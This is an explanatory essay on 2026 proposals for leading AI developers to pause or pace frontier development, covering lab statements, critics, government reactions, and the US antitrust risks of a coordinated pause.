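Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June 2026. It wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It suggested arms control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a real call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

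If Anthropic meant it, the laboratories were in an assurance game and verification might be enough, but Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that followed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for a pause. By September the list of signatories had grown to 1,386, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives, so a moratorium is its strictest form.

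That breadth helped people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted a coordinated slowdown "to survive", while others wanted only the option of one. Fortune suggested that the careful wording also reflected the politics of that summer. The US government had recently used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay and restrict the release of GPT-5.6. These compulsory pauses restricted the use of finished models but not research.

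OpenAI officially responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that by September 9, Pachocki thought laboratories might have to slow down as AI did more of the research and as monitoring became less reliable. Altman also discussed with his staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

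On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the call for a slowdown that Altman and Musk supported. He proposed a three-part plan and asked the government to back it. The head of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown. He runs the chip maker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if a slowdown were long.

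Neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. Later that month President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would need both joint action by companies and government measures to help monitor the companies and change their incentives.

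The companies' motives also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf objected to letting the industry set its own pace because a slowdown could protect the leader's position. The suspicion is fair, but it supports outside control more than it supports continuing to race.

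Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questioned Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei hopes rivals will copy a leader's good practices, but Mowshowitz argued that a leader who races towards superintelligence also encourages them to race.

Despite the delay he announced in November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build it first and believed that people could build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Much of the disagreement is about time. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years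 of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

### When stopping together is a conspiracy

American antitrust law is another problem for companies that want to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are one such kind, and Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to stop developing new models could be limiting output.

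The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, which Felstead's analysis ranks roughly like this:

| Version | Why a company stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | its own decision, under public pressure | low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | its promise to competitors | high |
| Shared auditor | its separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone | lower, but one firm's failure still limits another's output |
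| Legal duty | a statute | largely disappears |

To trust each other's pauses, companies need firm commitments, notice of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. In 2026, each company presented its pause as its own decision, which reduced the legal risk but also meant that rivals couldn't rely on the pause.

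Arguing that the pause protected the public might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about a catastrophe that could harm people who never bought the product, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

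On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than similar public statements, because companies can act alike without having agreed to do so. Private discussions about coordinating a pause could be more damaging to the companies.

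Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both could be right, since sharing a method for testing models carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing when to stop training them. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

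Felstead recommends guidance, which would help companies learn which kinds of cooperation regulators accept. But it would protect them only partly, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. Customers filed the September lawsuit, so a promise of leniency from the Justice Department would not have prevented it.

Felstead also warns against a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion, such as jointly delaying a cheaper model and claiming to do so out of caution. He considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposal to let the government block unacceptably dangerous training runs would work similarly, though a national law would bind only companies within its jurisdiction.
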